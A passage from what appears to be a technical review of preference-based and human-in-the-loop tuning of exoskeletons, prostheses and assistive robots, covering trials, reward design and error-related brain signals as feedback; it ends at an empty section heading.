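Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, tuned the walk of Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that can walk for its wearer without the need for crutches. Generating one stable gait takes a lot of computing time, so the group prepared a library of gaits in advance. They then had to find out which of these a given person would find comfortable. Several members of the group had worked on the search for spinal stimulation patterns, which used clinicians' comparisons. Their new algorithm, CoSpar, uses the wearer's comparisons instead.

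CoSpar fits a Gaussian process to the wearer's answers, using the probit curve. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw one or more plausible utility curves and find the gait at the peak of each.
2. Have the wearer walk with those gaits.
3. Ask which gaits they preferred, including any earlier ones they can still remember. They may also state no preference.
4. Ask for a suggested improvement, then update the utilities.

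Besides comparing gaits, the wearer can suggest changes. If someone walks with a 12-centimetre step and asks for a longer one, CoSpar records a made-up comparison in which the longer step wins. The wearer hasn't felt the longer step, so the algorithm can give this answer less weight than a real comparison. Suggestions are still valuable because they show which direction to search in, whereas comparisons only rank gaits the wearer has already tried.

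Wearers can also provide more information by remembering the previous gait and comparing each new one with it. This yields 19 comparisons from 20 trials, instead of the 10 they would get by trying gaits in separate pairs. The group tested these choices on 100 artificial utility functions, each with 900 possible settings, and allowed 150 trials. Learning was slowest with separate pairs, and suggestions helped in every version. However, the simulated suggestions always pointed in a direction that improved utility, whereas a real person may ask for a longer step and then dislike it.

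Three able-bodied people then walked in the exoskeleton. CoSpar could choose from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each person completed 20 trials, ending each one when they felt ready to judge it. They compared each gait only with the previous one because they had trouble remembering more than two. They could also ask for a step 1 or 2 centimetres longer or shorter.

After five trials, the algorithm had narrowed the search to a fairly small range of step lengths. After all 20, each person walked with three more gaits, those with the highest, average and lowest estimated utility, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them as the algorithm predicted, which would happen by guessing about once in 216 attempts.

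The ranking is good evidence that CoSpar had learned something about each person, but the test was easy. The three gaits came from the top, middle and bottom of the estimated scale, so the result doesn't show that the favourite gait was better than one with a step 1 centimetre longer. The group also didn't compare CoSpar with giving the wearer a dial to adjust the gait.

One of the three participants repeated the procedure with two settings at once, first step length with step duration and then step length with step width. These searches covered 150 and 90 combinations, again in 20 trials, and the blind rankings were consistent with the estimates. The group also measured energy use, but it was unrelated to preference because Atalante does the walking. None of the participants had the mobility impairments that the exoskeleton is for. Someone with little feeling in their legs would have to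 judge a gait by other sensations, such as the movement of their trunk, and their answers might be less consistent.

### Carrying answers over to new conditions

The setting a person prefers for a slow walk may be wrong for a fast one. Repeating the whole search at every speed would multiply the work, but ignoring speed could produce a compromise that suits no speed well. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) tested a method that treats answers given at one speed as weaker evidence about nearby speeds.

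Their Gaussian process multiplies two correlations, one for how similar the settings are and one for how similar the conditions are. In their simulations, neighbouring conditions had a correlation of 0.88 and the two most distant ones 0.14. People compared settings only within the same condition, so no comparison depended on whether slow walking is more pleasant than fast walking. Participants also labelled each setting unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. The model turned these labels into extra comparisons with less weight than direct answers, and it allowed ties.

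The simulations mixed artificial preferences that changed smoothly between conditions with ones that were unrelated from one condition to the next. When preferences were fully smooth and each condition had five trials, the sharing model recommended settings with an average utility of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning each condition separately gave 0.62, and pooling all answers regardless of condition gave 0.79.

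Sharing made results worse when preferences were unrelated or mostly unrelated. With fully unrelated preferences, the correlation between estimated and true utilities was 0.12 lower than with separate learning, averaged over different numbers of trials, and the recommended settings were slightly worse. With an even mixture, sharing made the estimates no more accurate overall but still led to better recommendations, which is possible because finding a good setting doesn't require accurate estimates for all the bad ones.

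The group then collected data from nine healthy adults. Six tried 101 settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds, and six completed 26 trials of an elbow exoskeleton in each of five combinations of load and prior exercise. Three people did both. Preferences did tend to be more alike when the conditions were similar. As people walked faster, they preferred a stronger and earlier push at the ankle.

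The table shows how closely each method's estimates, based on five trials per condition, matched a reference. For the simulations the reference was the true utility, and for the two exoskeletons it was a model fitted to all of a person's answers in that condition.

| Correlation with the reference | Separate | Pooled | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, smooth preferences | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
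| Ankle exoskeleton | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Elbow exoskeleton | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

With five trials per condition, sharing did as well as separate learning would have done with about eight for the ankle and six for the elbow. The advantage shrank with more trials, and by 20 trials sharing did slightly worse than separate learning for the elbow. Sharing also predicted answers outside the training data better than separate learning, although pooling did better still for the elbow at five trials.

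These results come from stored data. The order of settings didn't depend on anyone's answers, and no exoskeleton used the method to choose the next setting. The answers were also more consistent than they would be in everyday use, because participants who preferred a setting they had labelled as worse had to answer again until the two agreed. The human reference is also a model's estimate, so a closer match to it isn't necessarily a closer match to what the person wants.

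Designers would not know beforehand whether a wearer's preferences change smoothly. One safeguard would be to run the separate and shared models side by side and use whichever better predicts the wearer's next answers.

### Preferences that a designer writes in

Some systems described as following human preferences don't collect preferences from people. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) presents a simulator in which robot arms learn to help a simulated person with tasks such as eating, washing and dressing. The robot's reward combines a task reward, such as one for getting food into the mouth, with a "human preference" reward that subtracts up to seven penalties. The designers chose which penalties apply to each task and fixed their weights.

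| What the penalty covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moving the robot's hand fast | 0.25 |
| Pressing on the body away from the target | 0.01 |
| Pressing with more than 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
| Clothing pulling on the body | 0.01 |
| Pressing hard with a large tool | 0.01 |

The list is sensible, and it let each policy train for 10 million steps, or 50,000 attempts at a task. But the weights are the designers' guesses about what people in general want. Someone who would accept an occasional spill for a quicker meal has no way to tell the robot.

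The simulator can't reveal this kind of mismatch. In some experiments, Erickson and colleagues also trained the simulated person to move, and this cooperation raised the best robots' success rates by 30.4% on average. But they trained the person and the robot on the same reward, so the simulated person's goal was exactly what the designers had written down.

Comparisons could fit such a formula to each user. If the utility of a movement is the negative of the weighted sum of its penalties, each comparison a user makes is evidence about the weights. Bıyık uses reward functions with a fixed form for much of his work, partly because his approach has difficulty learning many unknowns. This formula has seven weights, far fewer than a neural network, so a user might be able to set them with a modest number of comparisons. Those comparisons could make spills matter less and speed matter more, but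 they couldn't add a quality missing from the formula, such as leaving the person enough time between mouthfuls to talk.

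## Trials of exoskeletons and prostheses tuned by preference

Most devices tuned by preference do less of the work than Atalante, the exoskeleton in the CoSpar trial. The wearer still walks or lifts with their own muscles, and the device adds a push that can hinder them if it is badly timed. Wearers have tuned these pushes either by adjusting the controls themselves or by choosing between pairs of settings that an algorithm proposes. So far, researchers have mostly tested both methods on healthy young adults.

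### Giving wearers the controls

Schäfer and colleagues gave 11 healthy people who had never worn an exoskeleton a thumbstick to adjust the four timings of a hip exoskeleton while they walked on a treadmill. They walked with it for about five minutes to get used to it, then tried settings until they were satisfied, which took 10.9 minutes on average and at most 16.2. The median participant tried about 30 settings, and one tried 111.

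The group then measured how much energy people used with their preferred settings and with the exoskeleton worn but producing no torque. Energy use was 16.6% lower with the preferred settings, and every participant saved at least 12%. People carried the exoskeleton's weight in both conditions, so the group adjusted for it and estimated a saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing the device.

The group didn't measure energy use with the timings that everyone started from, or with another participant's preferred timings, so it's unclear whether choosing the settings mattered. A sensible standard setting might have saved just as much energy. The group did move each preferred timing earlier and later by 4% and 8% of a stride, one timing at a time, and found no significant change in the saving. Timing may have little effect on energy use across a broad range around the preferred settings, or the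 differences may have been too small to detect in 11 people.

Participants also felt less in control of their walking. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.80 without torque to 0.49 with the preferred assistance, although the researchers had expected only a slight drop. Each participant answered the questionnaire for only one assisted setting, so it isn't clear whether a setting they disliked would have scored even lower.

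An earlier study, described in the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), used a simpler control. Kim Ingraham and colleagues gave wearers of powered ankle exoskeletons a tablet showing a blank grid. One axis controlled the torque and the other its timing, but the wearers didn't know what they were adjusting when they touched a point. First-time users took 1 minute 45 seconds on average to choose a setting.

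Adjusting two settings on a grid is easier than adjusting four with a thumbstick. Participants in Schäfer and colleagues' study changed only one timing in 97.5% of their adjustments, and some moved a timing in only one direction from its starting value. If an improvement requires changing two timings together, someone who changes one at a time may give up on it after the first change. Schäfer and colleagues therefore recommend that an algorithm guide the search.

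### Choosing between pairs

When an algorithm proposes pairs of assistance patterns to compare, the wearer doesn't have to decide which control to adjust. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) describes a test of a quick version of this method on eWalk, a 5-kilogram hip exoskeleton. The wearer walked for 20 seconds with one pattern, 5 seconds with no assistance and 20 seconds with another pattern, then said which pattern they preferred. Six numbers defined each pattern: the size of the peak, its timing and the time taken to reach it, for both the backward and the forward push on the thigh.

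Liu and colleagues also tuned six numbers on a hip exoskeleton, with people who had used the device before. *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons only to finish tuning a controller that had learned its timing in simulation. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (Lee, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) started with a neural network trained on existing preference data. The network ranked new settings, and the wearer compared the most promising one with their previous choice.

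| Trial | Participants | Device | Numbers tuned | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 13 | Ankle exoskeleton | 4 | Up to 50 | As long as the wearer wanted |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 healthy | Hip exoskeleton | 6 | 12 | 9 minutes, plus time to answer |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 healthy | Hip exoskeleton | 6 | 20 | About 21 minutes, including a check of the result |
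| Li and colleagues | 6 healthy | Hip exoskeleton | 2 | 30 | About 38 minutes |

The times for the eWalk trial and for Li and colleagues' trial follow from the length of each comparison. A method that uses fewer comparisons isn't necessarily better, because a search can stop before finding the best setting.

Lee and colleagues checked their results by pairing each wearer's final setting with random ones. Wearers chose the final setting 88% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could feel no difference. In Liu and colleagues' trial, the figure was 90.7%. But a random setting is easy to beat, and if everyone liked the same moderate push, a search could pass this test without personalising anything. Liu and colleagues also found that wearers chose the final setting less often when the random one resembled it, so the 90.7% partly reflects how much the random settings differed from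 the final ones. A harder test would pair each person's setting with the average of everyone else's.

Ramella and colleagues came closer to such a test by pairing each wearer's preferred pattern with versions in which the peak torque differed by 2 newton-metres or one of the timings differed by 7% of a stride. Most participants stuck to their original choice, but four of the eight did not when the change was to how long the push took to build up. The group suggests that people care less about the build-up time once the peak has the right size and timing.

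The model that learned from the eWalk answers may also have affected the result. It calculated each pattern's reward as a weighted sum of the pattern's six numbers, so it could represent a preference for a higher or lower value of each number, but not for a value in between. All eight people ended up with the backward push peaking close to the earliest time allowed. They may have wanted a peak that early, or perhaps even earlier than the range permitted, but a weighted sum would also favour the edge of the range for someone whose ideal lay slightly inside it.

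### Learning in simulation first

Most of these trials used comparisons to tune a fixed formula, without reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues combined comparisons with reinforcement learning. They first trained a simulated body with 22 muscles to walk at speeds from 0.5 to 1.7 metres per second. Next, they trained a separate policy to control a simulated exoskeleton on that body, with an automated reward that favoured torque in the direction of the hip's movement and penalised work by the hip muscles. They then trained a smaller program to imitate the exoskeleton's policy using only the angles and speeds of the two hips, which are all the real device can sense.

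On the real exoskeleton, this policy set the timing of the backward and forward pushes, and the wearer's choices set their strength. Jagodnik and colleagues proposed the same order for stimulated arms, with coded rewards in simulation first and human judgement afterwards. However, the wearer's choices only scale the policy's output and don't retrain it, so a wearer who dislikes the timing can't change it.

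All six participants ended up with a higher peak torque than the untuned policy gave them. The average peak rose from 5.1 to 8.3 newton-metres, and the exoskeleton delivered about 50% more power in the direction of movement, mostly because the torque was stronger. The muscles didn't reliably benefit, because in several participants the activity of a hamstring muscle changed differently than the simulation had predicted. Li and colleagues conclude that more mechanical power doesn't necessarily mean less muscle activity. They did not measure energy use.

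Four of the participants also walked freely while varying their speed. The personalised controller did 55% less work against the wearer's motion than a standard controller that bases its torque on delayed hip movements, while using only 9% less torque. This is good evidence for the timing learned in simulation, but weaker evidence for the preference tuning, because the group did not repeat the free-walking test with the untuned policy.

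Reinforcement learning has also tuned prosthetic knees. Helen Huang's group developed a learner that adjusts a robotic prosthesis's impedance, which is how strongly the joint resists movement in each phase of a step. Li and colleagues describe methods of this kind as optimising for measured goals, such as a symmetrical gait or close tracking of a target movement. A user could set the target by preference, such as how far the knee should bend, and the learner would then find the impedance settings that produce that movement. This approach suits a knee because a user can feel whether the leg swings too far but would struggle to judge many stiffness and damping values one by one.

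Ramella and colleagues cite research that tried to predict a person's preferred prosthetic ankle stiffness from measurements of their movement. Starting from an accurate prediction could reduce the number of comparisons the wearer has to make.

### Language models that rewrite the controller

Preferences can guide changes to a controller's structure as well as its settings. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models write and revise the program that controls an elbow exoskeleton. Each model received a description of the task, the hardware and the available sensor readings. Once its program had passed automatic checks, a participant performed the task while the system recorded his biceps and triceps activity, and then he described how the assistance had felt. The same model received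 his comments and the muscle measurements, and either kept the program or rewrote it for the next attempt.

In one program for curling a dumbbell, the controller used the elbow's angle and speed to determine whether the arm was going up or down. It added torque gradually on the way up and reduced it on the way down. If a wearer complains about resistance while lowering the arm, the model can use that complaint to change that part of the program.

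The only participant was a healthy 20-year-old man. He curled a 2-kilogram dumbbell, lifted a 2-kilogram box onto a table and carried a bag of water weighing about 17.5 kilograms for two steps. The programs came from five models, two from the GPT family and one each from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The first versions of the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi programs interfered so much with lowering the dumbbell that he couldn't finish three curls. After one round of feedback, he could complete all three tasks with every model's program.

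The paper's main results are reductions in muscle activity of 29.4% for the biceps and 35.2% for the triceps, compared with doing the tasks without an exoskeleton. This comparison is a fair way to judge whether the device is worth wearing for these tasks. It doesn't show how much the feedback helped, because some of the first programs had already reduced muscle activity by as much or more.

The participant's satisfaction and his muscle measurements sometimes moved in opposite directions. During curls with one GPT model's first program, his triceps activity was 39.2% lower than without the exoskeleton, but the help felt abrupt and he had difficulty lowering his arm. He was satisfied with the gentler revised program, but it reduced triceps activity by only 20.6%. With the water bag, the revised programs from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi all reduced activity in both biceps, but he was highly dissatisfied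 with all three.

Ma and colleagues had told the models to reduce muscle activity as long as the participant could complete the task, and to use his comments to interpret the measurements. The stated objective was therefore one an engineer would choose, although the model's revision for curls allowed more muscle activity in exchange for a movement he liked better. The programs also handled unexpected events poorly. When he dropped the water bag, the revised program from the same GPT model kept assisting, and all four recorded muscles worked harder than in a normal trial. A single round of feedback from one person can't show whether further rounds would bring the assistance closer to what he wanted.

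### Would the same person choose the same setting again?

By the 45th decision, most of Lee and colleagues' participants were repeatedly choosing the same setting, according to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023). This shows only modest repeatability, because the choices were made within one session. It is more convincing if a person restarts the whole search and reaches the same setting.

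The best evidence of this kind comes from a soft suit that supports the back during lifting. In *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit*, Arens, Quirk and colleagues (2025) tuned how much the suit helped with lifting and with lowering, in blocks of 12 comparisons. They first measured the smallest difference in assistance that people could notice, and used it to make the search more efficient. The preferred settings were consistent within each person.

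Wearers of the ankle exoskeleton with the blank grid also identified their preferences precisely, which surprised Ingraham because they had only the feel of the device to guide them. Shepherd and Rouse, who studied prosthetic ankles, found that people with amputations can be consistent too.

Other trials don't show whether preferences are repeatable. Schäfer and colleagues' participants tuned their exoskeleton only once. Liu and colleagues' protocol included two separate searches, but they compared participants using the average of the results, which hides any disagreement between the searches. Repeatability probably also depends on the setting. Eight of Schäfer and colleagues' participants made adjustments as small as 0.5% of a stride (about 5 milliseconds), which the researchers consider hard to feel. A designer could learn nothing about what the wearer wants from differences that small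 between attempts.

Even a consistent preference can change with practice. First-time users of the ankle exoskeleton wanted more assistance as they gained experience, and experienced users wanted much more than beginners did. A clinic that tuned the device only on the first day would probably set the assistance too low. The body also needs time to adapt to the assistance. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy use kept falling with training until they had walked for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. Their own participants chose settings well before that point.

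### How much do people differ?

In all these trials, people chose different settings. In Schäfer and colleagues' trial, participants' preferred timings differed by as much as 22.5% of a stride, about a fifth of a second at their walking pace. Li and colleagues' participants chose peak torques ranging from 5.4 to 10 newton-metres.

Part of this spread could be noise. If a second search with the same person would end a tenth of a stride away from the first, a difference of that size between two people means little. Arens and colleagues' finding is stronger because they reported that settings were consistent within people and different between them. Shepherd and Rouse's wearers were also consistent enough for differences of more than a few per cent in preferred stiffness to be meaningful.

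Some preferences are widely shared, however. Arens and colleagues' participants generally wanted more help with lifting than with lowering. In Schäfer and colleagues' trial, participants differed least on when the backward push should give way to the forward one, and the middle half chose timings within 5.5% of a stride of each other. The group suggests fixing that timing, or narrowing its range, so future wearers have less to tune.

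Predicting preferences from a person's body would save even more effort, but the evidence is mixed. Preferences for the back suit depended on body measurements, but height and weight had no effect on preferences for the ankle exoskeleton, although engineers commonly use both to tune exoskeletons and prostheses. The two devices assist very different movements, so both findings may be right. At least for ankles, asking wearers seems to provide information that their height and weight don't.

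### Preference and energy use

The usual alternative to asking wearers what they prefer is to search for the setting that minimises their energy use, estimated from their breath. Harvard's engineering school reports that this search took about twenty minutes to set two timings on a soft hip suit. Dormehl, a technology journalist, reports that walking with the suit used 17.4% less energy than walking without it.

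More ambitious searches take longer. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, people aged 65 and over spent four hours on training and optimisation with ankle exoskeletons to both increase their walking speed and reduce their energy use. The three participants in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* each had more than 70 hours of experience with this kind of tuning. By comparison, people can express a preference within seconds and without a breathing mask, which makes retuning much more practical.

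Preferred settings can also save energy, but the amount depends on the comparison. Liu and colleagues report a saving of 14.5% to 15.4% on the treadmill compared with wearing the exoskeleton unpowered. Compared with wearing no exoskeleton, the saving was 8.6% to 13.0%, and on an 800-metre outdoor walk it was 4.5%. Only two or three people took part in these tests.

None of those figures shows that a preferred setting saves more energy than one the wearer didn't choose. Liu and colleagues compared muscle activity under preferred and random settings, again in just two people. With random settings, peak activity was 19.0% higher at a slow walk and 22.8% higher at a moderate pace. This suggests that choosing by preference helps people avoid poor assistance, but not that it leads them to the most efficient setting.

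Schäfer and colleagues compared their participants' average choices with the results of three earlier studies that had minimised energy use. Each of those studies covered at least two of the four timings. The table gives the timings as percentages of a stride, counted from when the heel lands.

| Event | Average preferred timing | Timings that minimised energy use in two earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
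| Backward push begins | 95.3 | 96.0 and 92.2 |
| Backward push peaks | 20.0 | 21.1 and 10.2 |
| Forward push begins | 44.2 | 38.7 and 32.6 |
| Forward push peaks | 68.1 | 75.3 and 65.9 |

Only the preferred start of the forward push falls clearly outside the range of the earlier energy results, and it is later than both. The exoskeleton's initial setting may have contributed, because it was quite late and participants moved it earlier, perhaps stopping as soon as it felt good enough. For the peak of the backward push, the preferred timing is closer to one energy study's result than the two studies' results are to each other. The table therefore gives no sign that people choose very inefficient timings, but averages from different devices and participants can't show how close each person came to their own optimum.

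The two goals probably overlap because both favour a device that moves with the leg. Ramella and colleagues' participants consistently rejected patterns in which more of the exoskeleton's power opposed their movement. Such resistance is unpleasant and makes the muscles work harder. The patterns hardly changed how participants coordinated their hips and knees, which is reassuring for healthy people but doesn't show that preferred assistance would improve an impaired gait.

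Once the device no longer hinders the wearer, the settings people prefer can differ from those that save the most energy. Elliott Rouse, who led both ankle studies, points out in the University of Michigan's account that people barely notice changes in their own energy use, so they can't be expected to minimise it. Schäfer and colleagues think that their participants considered comfort as well as effort. They also cite research suggesting that a hip exoskeleton with the same peak torque could reduce energy use by 20% to 25% compared with not wearing it, whereas they estimated a saving of 13.1%. Their participants' inexperience may explain some of that gap.

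Whether comfort or efficiency should come first depends on why someone uses the device. A healthy hiker who finds the most efficient setting irritating loses little by choosing another, but a few per cent less effort might be worth some discomfort to someone whose illness makes every walk exhausting.

People with amputations often put extra load on the joints of their other leg, which raises the risk of osteoarthritis, and they may not feel that harm building up. Senatore, Takahashi and Malcolm (2023), in *Using human-in-the-loop optimization for guiding manual prosthesis adjustments*, therefore tuned a prosthesis simulator to reduce how sharply the other leg took up load at each step. They argue that users' opinions can mislead, for example if a user's previous prosthesis fitted badly. Their measurement-based search was also unreliable when tested on eight healthy people wearing the simulator.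 For five of them, it found a good combination of heel and leg height faster than trying all 16 combinations, but for the other three it was no faster or failed to settle.

The clearest evidence that preference can conflict with walking mechanics comes from people with impaired walking. *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization* (2026), by Choe and colleagues, reports movement data and preferences from nine stroke survivors, along with 96 sets of preferences from 36 clinicians. Each stroke survivor used a neuroprosthesis that helps point the foot downwards, the movement that pushes the body forward in walking. Choe and colleagues fitted models to the data and calculated the effect of choosing settings for preference alone or for mechanics alone. Settings chosen for one goal did poorly on the other.

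A few features of a person's walking could largely explain each patient's or clinician's preferences, but the features differed greatly between individuals, so a single formula for "good walking" would have suited few of them. Choe and colleagues instead balanced preference against measures of walking chosen for each patient. In their models, this significantly improved preference compared with optimising the measures alone, and it kept the measures from getting worse. They tested the balance only in the models, after the stroke survivors had finished walking.

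Schäfer and colleagues suggest another way to combine the two goals. The wearer would first find a comfortable range of settings within minutes, and a short search based on measurements would then fine-tune the settings within that range. Their results suggest that wearers might accept this, because shifting a single timing by up to 8% of a stride had little effect on the energy saving. However, they measured only energy use after those shifts, so it is not yet known how far a search could move the settings before the wearer objected.

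## Judging a device while using it

Most of the exoskeleton wearers in these trials had little to do except walk on a treadmill and pay attention to how the device felt. Someone eating a meal with a prosthetic hand is busy controlling it and may have no free hand to press a rating key. They also help produce the movement they are judging. If the prosthetic hand closes on a cup too late, the controller may have been slow, or the user may have tensed the muscle late.

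### Steering and rating at the same time

Mathewson and Pilarski's 2016 experiment had only one live participant. They followed it with a study of 13 people, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), in which a learner again moved a robot's left elbow to match its right one, this time only in simulation.

Participants wore a band of muscle sensors on the right forearm. They flexed the wrist when the robot's right elbow bent and relaxed it when the elbow straightened. With the left hand, they pressed one key to reward the learner (+1) and another to punish it (−0.5). The state included only the muscle signal and the angle of the left elbow, so the learner depended on the muscle signal to time the bending.

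Everyone completed three runs in random order, each a little over five minutes long. They gave only muscle commands in one run, and both commands and ratings in another. In the remaining run they gave only ratings, while a computer simulated the muscle signal. In every run, the learner also received an automated reward of 1 point when the left elbow was within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of its target, and otherwise lost points in proportion to the error.

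The two researchers found no significant difference between the conditions in how well the elbow tracked its target, how much people's muscle signals differed from the ideal, or how many ratings people gave. They write in their abstract that people seem to give less feedback when they are also steering, but this refers to a trend among individual participants that was not significant.

They also conclude that people can give ratings without making their commands worse. The study found no significant difference, but with 13 participants that is weak evidence. The muscle signals looked more variable when people gave both commands and ratings, some participants' robots tracked less accurately, and several people said they found it hard to concentrate on both tasks.

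The task was also too easy to show whether ratings given under divided attention are still useful. The automated reward already reflected the size of each error, and the learner converged on a good policy in every run, including those without ratings.

The timing of people's responses is more informative. When the robot's right elbow changed position, participants' muscle signals followed about 0.66 seconds later. Participants gave noticeably fewer ratings during the change, while they watched the movement and corrected their wrist, and more again once the arm was steady. Some participants seemed to train the robot to hold still first, then trained the movements. Like late key presses, ratings collected this way give more information about where an arm should stop than about how it should get there.

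Participants fell into at least two groups, those who gave more than 400 ratings in a five-minute run (more than one a second) and those who gave fewer. The people who gave the most ratings tended to have the most accurate robots, but the ratings may not be the reason, because someone who finds the task easy may have more attention left for both controlling the robot and rating it. Mathewson and Pilarski suggest limiting the number of ratings a person can give, partly to reduce fatigue, and anyone wearing a prosthesis all day would need such a limit.

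### Brain responses as ratings

One way to free the user's hands is to read the judgement from the brain. An *error-related potential* is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person notices a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it, and the person produces it without trying.

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) used these responses to train a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Each of the 12 able-bodied participants first watched about 350 movements, 20% of which went away from a target the participant knew. A program learned to distinguish responses to wrong movements from responses to right ones, using brain activity from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after each movement started. This preparation took an average of 25 minutes per device.

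The device then began again with random moves, and only the person knew the new target. After every move, the learner received a reward of −1 if the program detected an error response and +1 otherwise. The learner updated its action values from these rewards, just as it would have from key presses.

The program classified only 72% to 74% of the responses correctly. Even so, the devices reached their targets an average of 12 or 13 times in 100 moves, compared with about twice for random movement. The robot arms also learned to reach targets in directions that had not been targets during the preparation. This is good evidence that the program was detecting people's judgements rather than, for example, eye movements to the left or right.

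### How a detector's mistakes affect learning

Suppose a detector is right 75% of the time for both good and bad moves. A good move then gets an average reward of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, and a bad move gets −0.5. The difference is half of what a perfect detector would give, but the good move still gets the higher reward on average. The table shows how often the total reward ranks the two moves correctly if the detector's mistakes are independent.

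| Tries of each move | Good move ahead | Tied | Bad move ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% | 2% |

A small step size limits the damage from any one mistake. Iturrate and colleagues used 0.1. With that value, if later rewards are ignored, a false alarm lowers the value of a good move from 0.5 to 0.35, and three correct detections bring it back above 0.5.

The same detector would work poorly for cancelling movements immediately. If an arm makes 4 bad moves in 100, the detector catches 3 of them but also raises 24 false alarms. A device that reversed every flagged movement would be wrong eight times out of nine, and that error rate would rise as the arm improved.

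Repetition helps only when the detector's mistakes are random. Suppose that fast reaches startle the user, so the detector flags 60% of correct fast reaches but only 30% of slow reaches to the wrong place. If a flag gives a reward of −1 and no flag gives +1, the correct fast reach averages −0.2 and the wrong slow one averages 0.4. More practice would then reinforce the wrong reach.

The harm from each kind of mistake also depends on how the reward is set up. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), people commanded a robot arm with hand gestures, and their brain responses taught it what the gestures meant. The robot received a reward of 1 if the detector found no error response and 0 if it found one. A missed error therefore gave a wrong action the full reward, while a false alarm only withheld the reward from a right one.

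To miss fewer errors, the group checked two overlapping stretches of brain activity after each action and gave the reward only if neither contained an error response. Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a real one. The detector's average accuracy across right and wrong actions was about 90%. The real arm made about 5 mistakes in 60 actions, but the group had already trained the arm's learner on another person's gestures with perfect feedback.

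With the real arm, the detector missed about half of the errors for two of the seven people (three of six for one and three of seven for the other), and their robots made the most errors. This supports the group's view that missed errors do more harm, but the counts are small, since each robot made only four to seven errors.

Kim and colleagues' participants both commanded the robot and judged it, but they did one after the other. They made a gesture, then watched the arm move for about two seconds. Separating the tasks avoids dividing the person's attention, but it would be hard to do with a prosthetic hand, which the user steers continuously.

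### From watching a robot to wearing one

A worn device makes detection harder, partly because the wearer may feel a mistake before seeing it. In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, eight healthy people bent and straightened an arm inside a motorised brace. The brace occasionally pushed the wrong way for a quarter of a second, and the participants pressed a button with the other hand when they felt it. The button presses recorded when each person noticed the fault.

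In daily use there would be no button, and nobody would know in advance when a mistake might happen, so the detector would have to search the brain signal all the time. According to *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023), which describes eight people wearing a faulty brace, this often leads to many false positives during long periods of use.

The device can interfere with the recording too. In *Evaluation of a P300-Based Brain-Machine Interface for a Robotic Hand-Orthosis Control*, 22 people used a brain signal to choose commands with and without a motorised hand brace on. Detection took 1.57 seconds longer with the brace, possibly because its motors and power supply added electrical noise. The signal was a response to an item the person was looking for, but such noise would also affect responses to errors. The delay does little harm when someone is choosing a command, but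 it would matter more if a learner had to work out which movement had caused an error response.

The brain also responds to the wearer's own mistakes. Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, distinguish this response from the response to an interface that misreads a command. If a user tenses the wrong muscle and a detector can't tell the two responses apart, the controller loses reward for correctly following the user's command. A person pressing a rating key could also blame the device for their own mistake, but they could instead recognise the mistake and not press the key.

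The same group had people imagine moving their left or right hand to control a snake in a video game. The players believed they were steering, but the snake followed a set path, except for occasional wrong turns the researchers had added. The game was meant to resemble the quick decisions of real use, but most participants' brain signals did not contain usable commands at that speed. The researchers tested their learner afterwards on recorded brain signals and assumed perfect error detection. Their results therefore show what such a learner could do with ideal feedback, which no current detector provides.

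Other recent experiments have a similar gap. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the reward was 1 minus the estimated probability that a person's brain signals showed an error response, so a probability of 70% gave a reward of 0.3. Late in training, the simulated arm completed its task in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% with a detailed computed reward and 0% with a reward based only on success and collisions. But the brain signals were replayed recordings of people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment, so their reactions could not change as the simulated arm improved.

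*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* adds that the benefit depends on the brain signal's weight in the reward. For a prosthesis, someone would have to tune this weight as well. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that used these signals when people and robots worked together, all of them in laboratories.

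Error responses, which occur when a device does something the person did not expect, probably suit some judgements better than others. An exoskeleton that rubs the hip at every step is uncomfortable but soon stops being surprising, so its wearer might produce no error response. *NEuroMOrphic Neural-Response Decoding System for Adaptive and Personalized Neuro-Prosthetics’ Control* argues for using a broader signal, with implanted decoders adapting at home according to whether the patient's brain activity shows satisfaction with the result.

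### Learning from corrections

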